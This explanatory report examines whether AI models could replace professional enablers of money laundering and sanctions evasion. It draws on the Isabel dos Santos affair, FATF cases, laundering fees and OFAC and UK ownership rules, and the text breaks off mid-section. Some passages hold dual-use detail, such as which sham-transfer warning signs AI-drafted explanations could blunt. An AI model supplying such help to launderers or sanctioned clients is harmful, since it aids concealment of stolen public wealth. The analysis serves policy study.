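# AI assistants as professional enablers of money laundering and kleptocratic asset concealment

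## What do professional enablers do for people with money to hide?

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look lawful. The United Nations estimates that between 2 and 5 per cent of world GDP is laundered each year, according to *Professional enablers of illicit financial flows and high-risk service and jurisdictions*, a briefing from U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre. The wide range suggests how hard laundering is to measure. People with large sums to launder seldom do it alone. They hire lawyers, accountants, bankers, publicists and corporate service providers, which form and run companies for clients. Anti-corruption researchers call these professionals enablers when their services let a client hide, move or legitimise illicit wealth, whether the professional knows about it or just fails to look.

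Software can now do some of this work. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary prose. When connected to tools such as a browser or an email account, it becomes an AI agent, which can carry out tasks as well as give advice. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get the help anyway. How well refusals prevent misuse depends partly on who runs the model. Most of the strongest models run on servers controlled by their developers, who can watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run it unsupervised and retrain it to refuse less. How much this matters for laundering depends on what the human professionals do, and for whom.

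### How laundering works

The standard account of money laundering has three stages. In placement, dirty money enters the financial system, as when a drug dealer deposits cash in a bank. In layering, the money moves through accounts, companies and countries until tracing it back to the crime is slow and expensive. In integration, the owner gets it back in a form they can use openly, such as a house or a stake in a business.

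Much of the layering relies on companies. A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account or own a flat. Its registered directors and shareholders may be nominees, people who lend their names for a fee. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whoever is named on paper. A trust, in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit, can add another layer. All of these have lawful uses, which is a large part of the difficulty. A World Bank analysis of 213 big corruption cases from 1980 to 2010 found that over 70 per cent involved at least one company or similar vehicle that partly or wholly hid the owner.

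The criminologist Michael Levi (2022) cites that figure in *Lawyers as money laundering enablers?* He thinks the three stages describe corrupt elites poorly, because much of their money goes on jets, villas and fleets of cars, which lose value fast and look nothing like a careful return of money to the lawful economy. He prefers Platt's model of "enable, distance and disguise", which replaces the stages with a set of separations, each supplied by a professional. A company separates the criminal from the assets, its accounts separate the proceeds from what they pay for, and a trust separates the owner from the yacht.

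### Four kinds of help, and one client

U4's *Enablers of corruption, enablers of war* groups the services by purpose. Enablers help clients start a scheme, hide and launder the proceeds, enjoy the wealth, and whitewash their reputations. This list covers more than the textbook stages of money laundering because it includes work done before there is any money to hide and after the client has spent it.

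Isabel dos Santos bought services under all four headings. Her father, José Eduardo dos Santos, ruled Angola from 1979 to 2017, and Forbes named her a billionaire in 2013. The fullest account of her advisers is *How Africa’s richest woman exploited family ties, shell companies and inside deals*, the lead story of Luanda Leaks. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 36 media partners published Luanda Leaks in January 2020, using more than 715,000 leaked records. Dos Santos denies all wrongdoing and calls the accusations political persecution.

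Professional help can extend to drafting state decrees. In September 2015 Boston Consulting Group, hired by advisers to Isabel dos Santos, the daughter of Angola's president, pitched a 52-page plan to rescue Sonangol, the state oil company. The plan gave a leading role to Wise Intelligence Solutions, a Maltese company whose only shareholders were dos Santos and her husband, Sindika Dokolo. Boston Consulting and a Lisbon law firm, Vieira de Almeida, also revised a draft presidential decree that set up a commission to oversee the overhaul. Her father issued the decree a month later, and the finance ministry gave Wise a $9.3 million contract to advise the commission. One of Wise's accountants had doubted in an email that it had the staff or expertise, and Wise passed much of the work to Boston Consulting for $3.7 million and to the accounting firm PwC for $273,000. Dos Santos said the government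 wanted her international experience. Boston Consulting said it had reviewed the contracts and payment structures to avoid corruption risks.

The couple had more than 400 companies and subsidiaries for hiding and moving money, spread across 41 countries, with at least 94 in secrecy jurisdictions. ICIJ's *Western advisers helped an autocrat’s daughter amass and shield a fortune* describes one purchase made through them. In 2012 Dokolo and Sodiam, Angola's state diamond trader, bought control of the Swiss jeweller de Grisogono through two Maltese companies, one of which owned the other. Sodiam eventually put in more than $120 million, but a draft agreement gave Dokolo full control of the management. A British Virgin Islands company he owned received about $4 million of the state's money as a "success fee". Dokolo said he had earned the fee by negotiating the deal and had reinvested it in the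 business, along with far larger sums of his own.

By then banks were dropping the couple. Citigroup and Barclays abandoned financing deals linked to them. Santander refused to deal with dos Santos because she was a politically exposed person, someone considered a higher corruption risk because of their own or a relative's public office. The accountants and consultants kept working for the couple. According to ICIJ, this was because regulators had been fining banks heavily, while consultants had no legal duty to vet clients.

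The largest fees came after her father put her in charge of Sonangol in June 2016. The oil company paid about $131 million to a Dubai firm owned by a friend and business partner of hers. Bank records described in ICIJ's *Banking documents reveal consulting giants’ cash windfall* show that $31.2 million of it went to Boston Consulting, $21.4 million to PwC and $15.4 million to McKinsey. The records do not show where another $31.5 million went after Dubai. Dos Santos says that the consultants delivered real services and that she had no connection to the Dubai firm.

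Helping clients enjoy their wealth involves more routine work, such as conveyancing, registering assets and providing board members. A Maltese shell company bought a $55 million apartment in Monte Carlo for the couple, and a British Virgin Islands shell company bought a $35 million yacht, which an Isle of Man firm registered.

Isabel dos Santos began whitewashing her reputation in earnest in 2013, when a Forbes article traced her fortune to her father's favours. She hired Portugal's best-known public relations consultant, and invitations to speak followed. Africa Is a Country's *Laundering Isabel dos Santos* (2020), an opinion piece, blames the London School of Economics, Warwick and a Yale student association, among others, for giving her a platform. In December 2019 she hired a Washington lobbying firm one day after reporters sent her their questions. Quartz's *Isabel dos Santos hired Trump-tied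 lobbyists upon learning of Luanda Leaks* reports that her two contracts with the firm were worth $2.2 million for a year of meetings and media placement. She also cited consultants in defending her record, telling a news agency that she had passed the vetting of "consultants who are in the top five worldwide".

### What the courts have decided

Most of this remains allegation, and the rulings so far are mixed. The clearest finding against Isabel dos Santos came in 2023, when a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that she had illegally diverted €52.6 million from Sonangol to a company that she and her husband owned, according to ICIJ's *Director ‘mismanagement’ enabled Isabel dos Santos to illegally divert millions*. The court found that everyone who signed the resolutions behind the payment knew the dates were false, and that two directors should have realised what she was doing.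 The case was an inquiry into a company's affairs, not a criminal trial.

A London judge froze £580 million of Isabel dos Santos's assets worldwide in December 2023 at the request of Unitel, the Angolan telecoms company she once helped to run (The Portugal News, 2024). A freezing order keeps assets in place while a claim proceeds, but does not decide it. In 2024 the British government put her on its sanctions list, a decision made by ministers rather than a court. ICIJ's *UK sanctions Angola’s Isabel dos Santos and associates for stealing country’s wealth* also mentions asset freezes in Portugal and the United States.

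On 12 May 2026, however, the Lisbon Court of Appeal unanimously rejected two banks' claims of fraud and bad faith over loans for Isabel dos Santos's purchase of Efacec, an engineering company. Alves (2026), in *Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa dá razão a Isabel dos Santos*, reports that the court found the purchase was financed with private bank credit and no Angolan state money, though the article relies partly on a statement from dos Santos's side. The case concerned one debt and has no bearing on Sonangol.

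The criminal case in Angola concerns Sonangol and has not reached a verdict. Prosecutors put the state's loss at more than $208 million. In November 2025 the Supreme Court dropped three of the eleven charges, according to Lusa's *Isabel dos Santos acquitted of three of 11 crimes by Supreme Court* (2025). "Acquitted" overstates the ruling, because two of the three charges were dropped only on time limits. The court also declined to indict PwC, on the ground that Angolan law at the time did not make companies criminally liable. The defendants appealed against the remaining charges. Maka Angola's *Unitel Vai à Bolsa com Litígios Judiciais em Aberto* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, this was the only case known to have reached committal for trial. The same article casts doubt on whether Angola had good legal grounds for nationalising dos Santos's Unitel shares in 2022, which her company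 is contesting in court. That doubt carries some weight because the site's founder co-wrote the Forbes exposé.

The advisers have faced lighter consequences. PwC cut ties with her companies in January 2020 and dismissed two Lisbon employees. Police later searched PwC and Boston Consulting offices, as ICIJ's *Police search PwC, Boston Consulting Group offices in Angolan corruption probe* reported. McKinsey said its internal inquiries had found nothing irregular.

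### Complicit, negligent or deceived

U4 declines to judge how much the advisers knew in any of its cases. Its briefing uses a four-step scale from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Unwitting professionals are involved because the client lied or their checks missed something. Wilfully blind professionals avoid making the checks. Corrupt professionals, on this scale, seek out high-risk clients as a line of business, and complicit professionals knowingly help to commit the crime.

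Levi's article describes two English cases that differ in how much the lawyers seem to have understood about what they were doing. Bhadresh Gohil, a solicitor, set up front companies that issued fake consulting invoices for James Ibori, a Nigerian state governor, and went to prison for it. Another London lawyer moved millions out of Zambia, apparently believing he was acting for the country's security services, and the money ended up benefiting Zambia's former president, Frederick Chiluba. The High Court called the lawyer dishonest, but the Court of Appeal thought it more likely that he was honest but foolish.

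The de Grisogono accounts are just as hard to classify. A PwC accountant in Malta asked whether the company that received the success fee had links to the shareholders. The couple's administrator replied that he did not know, although internal messages indicate that he did. PwC seems not to have pursued the question. The emails fit both an unwitting accountant who was lied to and a wilfully blind one who dropped an obvious question. Some people in the same position did more. A director of one of the couple's Isle of Man companies, for example, complained after finding an unexplained $50 million credit on its bank statement, and soon resigned.

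Levi argues more broadly that campaigners talk about lawyers with more confidence than the evidence supports. Lawyers went beyond normal business in few of the known cases, and arranging a client's affairs to avoid outside scrutiny is usually legal. In one set of more than 100 property-laundering cases, lawyers made up 23 per cent of the professionals involved in Canada, 29 per cent in Britain and 36 per cent in the United States. These shares don't show what the lawyers suspected. Nobody publishes figures on the clients law firms turn away, and professional secrecy prevents researchers from observing lawyers with their clients. Most of the evidence therefore comes from leaks and prosecutions, which over-represent accepted jobs.

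Levi is uneasy about the word "enabler". "Gatekeeper" is more neutral, since gatekeepers also keep people out. The OECD reserves "professional enabler" for those who act intentionally, while journalists and campaigners often apply it to anyone who failed to stop the money. Levi sees one merit in the looser usage, which is that it directs attention to what a crime needs in order to work rather than to who is to blame. But it ignores what the professional knew. The looser usage is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require anyone to settle what a program knows.

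### The kleptocrat as a client

Kleptocracy is rule by people who use state power to enrich themselves, often under laws they have written to make it legal. Kleptocrats need different help from advisers than drug traffickers do. A trafficker's income is criminal nearly everywhere and much of it arrives as cash, so the first problem is getting it into the banking system, a step called placement. A ruling family's money may never have been outside that system. Isabel dos Santos owned a quarter of Unitel, which got its mobile licence from the dos Santos government and paid its shareholders more than $5 billion in dividends between 2006 and 2015, by ICIJ's calculation.

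The money may also be lawful in the country it came from. In 1992 her father had the constitution changed so that nobody could prosecute a president for official acts other than bribery or treason. ICIJ argues that this allowed him to hand public assets to family and friends. A foreign lawyer who asks whether such wealth is the proceeds of crime may be told, correctly under local law, that it is not, or may get no clear answer. The English High Court ordered Chiluba to return $46 million, but a Zambian court refused to enforce the order and a Zambian magistrate acquitted him of theft.

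That protection can end when a new leader takes power. Angola's new president dismissed dos Santos from Sonangol less than two months after succeeding her father, and later cancelled her public works contracts. This risk gives ruling families a strong reason to hold property abroad, although Levi points out that most kleptocrats must also keep a good deal at home to stay in power.

A president's daughter can't hope, as a trafficker can, that a banker has never heard of her, and her status as a politically exposed person triggers extra checks wherever she applies. Dokolo complained that opening a European bank account was "almost impossible" for someone like him, and he gave this as his reason for using offshore companies. The client therefore wants secrecy for particular assets and, for herself, public standing that persuades a bank or business partner to deal with her.

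## Which parts of an enabler's work can AI take over, and what would that save?

Isabel dos Santos bought advice, documents, companies, directors and introductions, often from the same few firms. A language model can supply only some of these, so how much work it could take over, and what that would save, depends on which of them a client is buying.

FATF's *Professional Money Laundering* (2018) draws on cases from more than 20 countries to describe people who launder money for a fee, whether they know the money is dirty or take care not to find out. The dozen services it lists include advice, company registration, false paperwork, staged lawsuits and the hiring of money mules, who move funds for others, often through their own bank accounts. According to FATF, some criminals pay for these services because they don't know how to launder money reliably, and some because they want distance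 between themselves and the proceeds. An AI model can help with the know-how, but it can't provide the distance, which comes from using other people's names, accounts and signatures.

### Eight things a client pays for

An enabler's service has roughly eight parts. The entries in the middle column are judgements based on the nature of the work, not test results.

| What the enabler supplies | Can a model supply it? | What the client still needs |
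|---|---|---|
| Legal and tax knowledge | Largely | Someone answerable for mistakes |
| Design of a structure | Partly | Experience of how courts, banks and registries behave |
| Drafting | Largely | Signatures, and sometimes a notary |
| Filing | Partly | A licensed agent, where the law demands one |
| A name or an address | No | A person or a building |
| Bank access | No | An account holder whom the bank accepts |
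| Professional credibility | No | A licence and a reputation |
| Legal secrecy | Not normally | A lawyer |

AI can most easily take over supplying legal knowledge and drafting documents. Current models can explain company, trust and tax law in many countries, and lawyers and accountants already use them for research and first drafts. Designing a structure is harder, because it has to survive tax audits, divorces and changes of government, and a client who needs advice can't easily tell a sound plan from a bad one that reads well. A client can at least sue a lawyer over a bad plan, although someone hiding stolen money may not want to discuss it in court.

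The best official evidence on how much lack of knowledge holds criminals back concerns trusts. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) rates trusts set up in the United States as a lower risk than foreign ones, partly because they "require specialized knowledge to establish and administer". The Treasury says criminals are more likely to pick something simpler and quicker. An AI model that explains trusts for almost nothing weakens that reason. It doesn't affect the Treasury's other reasons, which are that a trust involves several parties, the trustee owes legal duties, and American investigators can get the records through the courts.

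The same assessment suggests that cheap accounting knowledge would matter less. It rates American accountants as a low risk because they mostly keep books and give advice, and have no special power to register a company or open an account. Prosecutors have rarely caught them selling laundering services in the past ten years. If launderers in the United States seldom hire accountants for what they know, a free substitute would save them little. But another country told FATF that crime groups there favour accountants for their range of skills.

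The skills an enabler provides are sometimes very simple. FATF describes a chartered accountant in Singapore who set up three companies for members of a foreign syndicate and acted as their resident director. After the clients left for good, the companies took in more than S$650,000 from frauds. A court sentenced the accountant to 12 months in prison for laundering offences and for neglecting his duties as a director. His knowledge of company law was ordinary. He was useful because he lived in Singapore and would put his name on the forms, which no model can do.

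AI can take over only part of the filing. Much of it is filling in forms, which software does well, and an AI agent may be able to submit them too. But many offshore registries accept applications only from a licensed local agent, who has to check the client.

Bank access depends even more on people. In an Italian case in FATF's report, a lawyer and his accountant brother introduced drug traffickers to the general manager and chairman of a foreign bank that was short of cash. One of the traffickers deposited about €15 million in his own name, and the manager received €1.3 million. A lawyer can also let clients use his own account. American lawyers hold clients' money in pooled accounts, and the US Treasury says the bank typically knows who the lawyer is but not who the clients are. One lawyer received a nine-month sentence after he moved $3 million through his trust account to keep it from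 a lawful seizure.

Credibility often means knowing the right people. A Palermo lawyer who managed money for a Mafia group gave it access to the elite social network he had built through his practice. A model can write a persuasive letter of introduction, but the letter's value depends on who signs it. Lawyers also offer secrecy, because legal privilege protects what a client tells them. Conversations with a chatbot don't normally have that protection.

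### What the services cost now

A shell company usually costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, depending on the country and on what the agent includes, so launderers can afford to use many of them. *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, describes an alleged scheme that used 150 companies and 170 bank accounts for about $20 million in drug money. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 each, the companies would have cost 0.75 per cent of that money.

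People who move dirty money charge a percentage, and FATF's report records several rates. Altaf Khanani, whose network laundered billions of dollars a year for drug gangs and other groups, charged 3 per cent. An underground bank in Vancouver took 3 to 5 per cent from gamblers bringing money out of China and 5 per cent for laundering and transfers. A Bulgarian payment company earned up to 9 per cent on card transactions in a Venezuelan currency fraud. The lowest rate, less than 0.4 per cent, went to a British mechanic who was paid £20,000 for passing £5.3 million in cash through bank accounts and was jailed for six years.

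According to FATF, a launderer's fee depends partly on the complexity of the scheme and the methods used, which require expertise. Most of the other factors concern risk and logistics, including the launderer's reputation, the countries involved, the size of the banknotes, how fast the client wants the money and recent police activity. AI advice does not reduce the physical work of moving cash in small notes.

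Newer figures show that laundering prices can fall a long way without AI. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2024 and quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Chinese money exchanges in the United States launder cartel cash for 0.5 to 2 per cent, compared with 5 to 10 per cent or more for older methods. The exchanges can charge the cartels so little because they sell the cartels' dollars at a high price to Chinese citizens who want more foreign currency than China allows them to obtain. The exchanges have also offered to cover the loss if thieves or the police take the money, according to the Congressional Research Service.

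These services have spread quickly. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, counted nearly 1,800 active wallets belonging to Chinese-language laundering networks in 2025, up from a handful a few years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that the networks handled $16.1 billion that year. A chatbot is a poor substitute for these networks because a cartel can already hire them cheaply and have them bear the risk of loss.

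Small criminals pay launderers a larger share than cartels do. In one American case, launderers kept about 20 per cent of the money that Nigerian blackmailers had extorted from boys and young men. A Maryland man who passed on the proceeds of romance and email frauds usually took 20 per cent or more, at least ten times the rate cartels pay.

These prices are all for moving money. A lawyer who designs a trust for a minister charges by the hour or by the job, and nobody publishes prices for work the client wants kept secret.

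### Who would gain from cheaper advice?

The overall saving depends on how much of the total bill AI can reduce. Suppose, using invented figures, that a client pays $20,000 for advice, $5,000 to form the companies and $10,000 for nominees and addresses, or $35,000 in all. If AI cuts the cost of advice by 80 per cent and leaves the other costs unchanged, advice falls to $4,000 and the total to $19,000.

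| Sum to hide | Cost with human advice | Cost with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 35% | 19% |
| $526,000 | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| $10 million | 0.35% | 0.19% |

The middle sum is the median loss in US money-laundering cases that ended in a sentence in 2024, up from $208,000 five years earlier, according to US Treasury figures.

Saving $16,000 probably matters little to an oligarch with $10 million to hide. For an official who has taken $100,000 in bribes, fees fall from more than a third of the money to less than a fifth, which might make concealment worthwhile for some people who wouldn't have bothered before. On these numbers, AI affects how many people can afford concealment more than how well the richest can hide their assets.

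The result depends heavily on the assumption that advice is the largest item. If advice cost $5,000 rather than $20,000, the same 80 per cent cut in its price would lower the total only from $20,000 to $16,000. Even if advice were free, the client in the first example would still pay $15,000 for companies, nominees and addresses. That is 15 per cent of a $100,000 bribe, and it goes to people who can refuse the job, raise their prices or talk to the police.

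The minor official may also never have paid for the $35,000 package, since putting the flat in a cousin's name costs next to nothing. Even $19,000 looks expensive by comparison. Researchers use the word uplift for how much further someone gets with an AI system than with the other means available to them, and those means include the cousin as well as the lawyer. The official might still gain if a model helped them find a safer option they hadn't known about, but it is hard to guess how often that would happen.

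Secrecy may attract an oligarch to AI far more than price does. Every adviser is a possible witness, and Luanda Leaks showed how many documents advisers accumulate. A client who asks a model the early, incriminating questions tells fewer people, but leaves a written record on an AI company's servers unless the model runs on the client's own machine.

### If expertise no longer passes through a few people

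Very rich clients seem to rely on a small number of advisers. Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Systems of Secrecy*, tried to measure this with ICIJ's database of offshore leaks, which includes the Panama, Paradise and Pandora Papers. They selected 79,458 clients from Russia, mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States, and the 5,711 intermediaries (lawyers, accountants and other wealth managers) who set up their offshore entities. They mapped them as a network, with a point for each client or adviser and a line for each business tie.

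The clients had an average of 1.036 ties each, so nearly all of them dealt with a single adviser. Most advisers had few clients and a small number had a great many, a pattern network scientists call scale-free. Such a network withstands random losses well but can break into disconnected pieces if someone removes its best-connected members.

Chang and colleagues simulated this by deleting the three advisers with the most clients, one after another, from each of the four national networks. After each deletion they measured how large the network still was and how many routes still joined one client to another. The American and Hong Kong networks changed little, but the Russian and mainland Chinese ones collapsed after one or two deletions. They also tried deleting the advisers who most often lay on the shortest paths between other points in the network, a common way of finding brokers. This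 usually did less damage, although it may have done more at the first deletion in the Russian network.

The study looked separately at 26 Russians whom Western governments sanctioned after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and found that just 124 points in the database connected them all. One London firm with only 369 clients appears in the records with six of the 26, while Appleby's Bermuda business, with more than 72,000 clients, served two of them. The study concludes that governments might do more by sanctioning a few wealth managers than by pursuing their clients one at a time.

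The advice to sanction wealth managers holds only if their clients can't easily replace them. Chang and colleagues say that the firms that file the paperwork are easy to replace, because others can learn the local rules, while wealth managers have complex cross-border skills that are hard to find. If the managers are scarce because of their skills, AI threatens the strategy, since a client whose manager is sanctioned could get the expertise from a model and hire a cheap firm to do the filing.

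But according to the study, clients from autocracies find their advisers by word of mouth among family and friends, and tell them as little as they can. This suggests that trust is scarce, and a model can't copy trust so easily. The figures for the 26 Russians fit this explanation better than a shortage of skill, since a large offshore law firm like Appleby had plenty of skill to sell but only two of them as clients. The figures aren't conclusive, because a large firm may also turn risky clients away to protect its reputation, as the study notes.

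The managers' legal role is another reason to doubt that software could replace them. In Russia Matters' *To Truly Pressure Russia’s Oligarchs, the West Should Target Their Wealth Managers*, Chang explains that offshore clients don't formally own their assets. The managers create structures that hold a yacht or villa, and control them on the client's behalf. A model can describe such a structure, but it can't be the trustee or director because it has no legal personality.

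The simulation is weaker evidence than the word "collapse" suggests. If nearly every client has one adviser, deleting the adviser cuts those clients off by construction. The collapse is in the map of connections, and clients can't find a new lawyer in the model. The researchers also warn that leaks give only fragments of a much larger system, and Appleby's client list is enormous partly because its files were among those leaked. The study is good evidence that some clients depend on very few people, but it doesn't show how long they would take to recover from losing them.

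The supply of AI is also concentrated. Most people who use a strong model reach it through a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If clients took their questions to a few AI companies instead of a few wealth managers, a government would still have a small number of firms to pressure.

AI companies would be weaker hubs than wealth managers. A wealth manager knows the client's name, family and assets, but an AI company may see only a series of questions about holding companies from someone who could be a law student. Losing a trusted manager may set a client back by months, while a user whose account is closed can try another AI company the same afternoon. Users can also run open-weight models without going through any company, and even a less capable model can explain how a trust works.

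If expertise becomes easy to get, governments can still apply pressure where a person signs for something. Sanctions would lose force against a manager who only gives advice but keep most of it against one who holds the assets. Nominee directors would matter more than before.

### What criminals have actually done with AI

Public evidence so far covers stealing money with AI much more than hiding it. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure criminals' use of AI. TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, scores four kinds of crypto crime out of 100, based on how common AI is in each, how many stages of the crime it reaches and how advanced the use is. The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams score highest by a wide margin, and drug markets score lowest, partly because buyers distrust any site that looks machine-made.

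TRM has not seen ransomware gangs use AI to launder their ransoms across blockchains. It thinks this is probably because ordinary software already does the job, so AI adds little. A case in FATF's 2018 report supports this explanation. Years before ChatGPT existed, programmers for a Russian network that laundered money for online drug shops had built a tool that automatically moved payments between electronic wallets.

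TRM Labs says the difficult part is turning the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which takes bank or exchange accounts, identity checks and mules. Forgers sell AI-generated identity papers and faked video to people who want to open accounts or unfreeze funds. This is the only case in the record where AI substitutes for something in the lower half of the list of eight. A forged identity can stand in for a nominee's name, though a proper check may expose it.

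TRM sells investigation software to police forces and banks, so it benefits if they believe that criminals are adopting AI quickly. Its scores also rest partly on its own experts' judgement where it has nothing to measure, so the rise from 28 to 54 is better read as an informed opinion than as a measured doubling. Its failure to find AI in ransomware laundering carries more weight, because TRM would benefit from reporting the opposite. Even so, a blockchain records transfers but not who or what planned them. The report also treats crypto crime as a reasonable guide to crime in general, which seems doubtful for kleptocrats, whose wealth is largely in companies and property.

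AI companies publish threat reports about people they catch misusing their models. The cases TRM cites from these reports are about getting money. Anthropic found one criminal using its coding tool to extort at least 17 organisations, with demands that sometimes passed $500,000, and another selling ready-made ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200. Google's security researchers have documented malware written with AI help. Kits at that price open hacking to people who couldn't have built the tools themselves, and cheap advice would do roughly the same for concealment.

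In May 2026 the head of AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, went further than TRM, saying criminals were increasingly using AI to fabricate identities, forge documents and rapidly disguise the proceeds of scams. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Watchdog Says Money Launderers Ramping Up AI for Scams* (2026) also quotes him as saying that technology was in some cases automating laundering techniques once carried out by hand. The two accounts are compatible, because he was describing scam money in general and TRM's negative finding covers ransoms on a blockchain. Both accounts include forged identities and documents.

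The Law Society's *Money laundering risks and threats*, a guide for solicitors, reports that Britain's National Crime Agency expects generative AI to strengthen existing frauds more than it creates new ones. It says that professional enablers are still concealing and moving criminal assets, and gives no indication that corrupt officials have started to manage without lawyers. It calls offshore companies and trusts the "main method" for laundering the proceeds of corruption.

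Corrupt officials might be using AI without being detected. Fake documents and cloned voices leave evidence that a bank or a victim can find, but advice leaves hardly any. If an official learned about trusts from a chatbot and then paid an agent to set one up, he would look like any other well-read client in the agent's files.

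## How could AI help people evade sanctions?

Sanctions are harder for a wealthy client to get around than a wary banker. Once a government puts someone on its sanctions list, as Britain did with Isabel dos Santos in 2024, the law forbids almost everyone in that country from dealing with that person's property. The client then needs assets such as villas and holding companies to belong, or seem to belong, to somebody else. How much AI could help depends on how banks decide who owns the property they hold.

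### What a firm has to do

In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the sanctions list. Its British counterpart is the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI). OFAC and OFSI's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) compares the two systems. An American bank that finds it is holding a listed person's money must block it, so that nobody can move it without permission, and tell OFAC within 10 business days. It must report again every year while it holds the money. British firms have a similar duty, but call it "freezing" rather than "blocking".

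People whose assets are frozen still own them. The Council of the EU (2024) explains in its guidance that a listed person may keep living in their house or driving their car, but needs permission to rent out the house or use the car as a taxi.

OFAC can fine a firm that didn't know it was dealing with a listed person, and since June 2022 OFSI has been able to do the same. Under EU law, by contrast, a firm isn't liable if it neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaching sanctions.

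A firm can easily check a customer's name against a sanctions list. But the customer is often a company that isn't on any list, and the firm then has the harder task of working out who owns or controls it.

### The 50 per cent rule and its cousins

Under US sanctions rules, a company counts as blocked if listed persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or through other companies. Suppose one listed person owns 30 per cent of a company, another owns 25 per cent, and an unsanctioned person owns the remaining 45 per cent. The company is blocked because the two listed stakes add up to 55 per cent, and the unsanctioned shareholder's money is stuck in it too.

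The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If this company owned 60 per cent of a subsidiary (an invented figure), the subsidiary would be blocked too, because the parent is itself a blocked person and its full 60 per cent counts. It would be wrong to multiply the stakes and conclude that the two listed persons own only 33 per cent of the subsidiary.

The EU and Britain use similar thresholds but treat the example differently.

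| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more, or a majority interest | More than 50% of shares or votes |
| Stakes of different listed persons | Added together | Added together | Generally not added together |
| Stakes of 30% and 25% | Company blocked | In principle, owned by listed persons | Not caught by ownership alone |
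| Control without ownership | Not part of the 50 per cent rule | Counts | Counts |

Firms have the most trouble with the case in the bottom row. The EU guidance lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or the right to use a company's assets. If one is present, the firm should treat the company as controlled by the listed person unless the facts show otherwise.

Britain goes further and considers what a listed person could do if they wanted to. The UK government's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) gives the example of a founder who, after sanctions are imposed, transfers all his shares to three associates and resigns as a director. The associates run the company without consulting him. But an old deed still lets him replace most of the board whenever he likes, so there is good reason to think he could control the company,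 even though he has never used the deed.

A bank can't tell from a share register whether a sanctioned person controls a company. In February 2026 the British government asked firms how they deal with this problem, and 42 replied. According to OFSI's *Ownership and control*, a bulletin on the replies, firms meet it most often in Russian cases and with trusts, and their costs rise when they have little information. The government is considering whether to add sanctioned people's stakes together and lower the ownership threshold to "50% or more", as the EU and the United States do, but it hasn't changed the test yet.

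Clients used to pay sanctions lawyers to explain these differences between countries, but a model can now explain them using the public rules and guidance. A compliance officer at a small firm has far more reason to ask than someone trying to evade sanctions, but both may ask about the 50 per cent rule in exactly the same words.

### When the arithmetic is right and the answer is wrong

OFAC has spent several years closing off a route that a good adviser could otherwise offer a sanctioned oligarch: giving up enough shares on paper to pass the American ownership test while keeping the benefit. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026) says that a listed person who gives property away only on paper still has an interest in it, so the property stays blocked.

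Most of the advisory's examples involve transfers that benefit family members. One oligarch put his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Another sanctioned person moved millions of dollars into trusts for his young children and then tried to send the money through American banks. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his four children. OFAC decided that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through American banks.

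The most expensive case concerns Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch whom the United States sanctioned in April 2018. GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, kept managing an investment for him until May 2021, dealing with his nephew. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked because no sanctioned person owned half or more of it. In June 2025 OFAC fined the firm almost $216 million, partly for failing to comply with a subpoena.

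*The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, an article by the American law firm Jenner & Block, compares this case with two settlements from December 2025. IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, paid about $11.5 million over money it had raised from Kerimov. A lawyer who had once worked for the US government paid $1.09 million for helping to run a trust connected to a sanctioned Russian. Both had received legal advice that the property was not blocked, but the advice did not protect them. In all three cases OFAC relied on what the people involved knew, or should have known, from their own dealings with the oligarch and his representatives.

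A language model asked the same legal question would probably have given the same answer as the lawyers at almost no cost, and the answer would have been no more useful. Better drafting would not have fixed the weak point, which was that GVA's managers knew whose money it was.

Better drafting might help in one way, though. OFAC lists seven warning signs of a sham transfer, and two of them depend largely on what people say: a transfer with no clear business purpose, and vague or evasive answers to a bank's questions. A model can write a sensible-sounding business reason for almost anything, and can answer a compliance officer's follow-up questions without sounding flustered. Better drafting doesn't change the facts behind the other five signs, which concern the price, the buyer's relationship to the seller, the shape of the structure, the timing, and whether the sanctioned person is still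 involved.

AI-generated documents may be a bigger problem for the British test than for the American one. To apply the British test, a firm has to judge what someone could do if they chose to, which means reading deeds, minutes and correspondence that AI can easily produce in quantity. This is a guess about the future, since OFSI's respondents complained of having too little information and none of OFAC's examples depends on a large volume of convincing documents.

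### What intermediaries supply

Governments under sanctions evade them to sell goods, buy parts and get paid, and oligarchs hiding yachts are a small part of all evasion. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) studies how these governments do it, focusing on money for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Countries in FATF's network named North Korea as the most serious threat, and many also submitted cases involving Iran and Russia.

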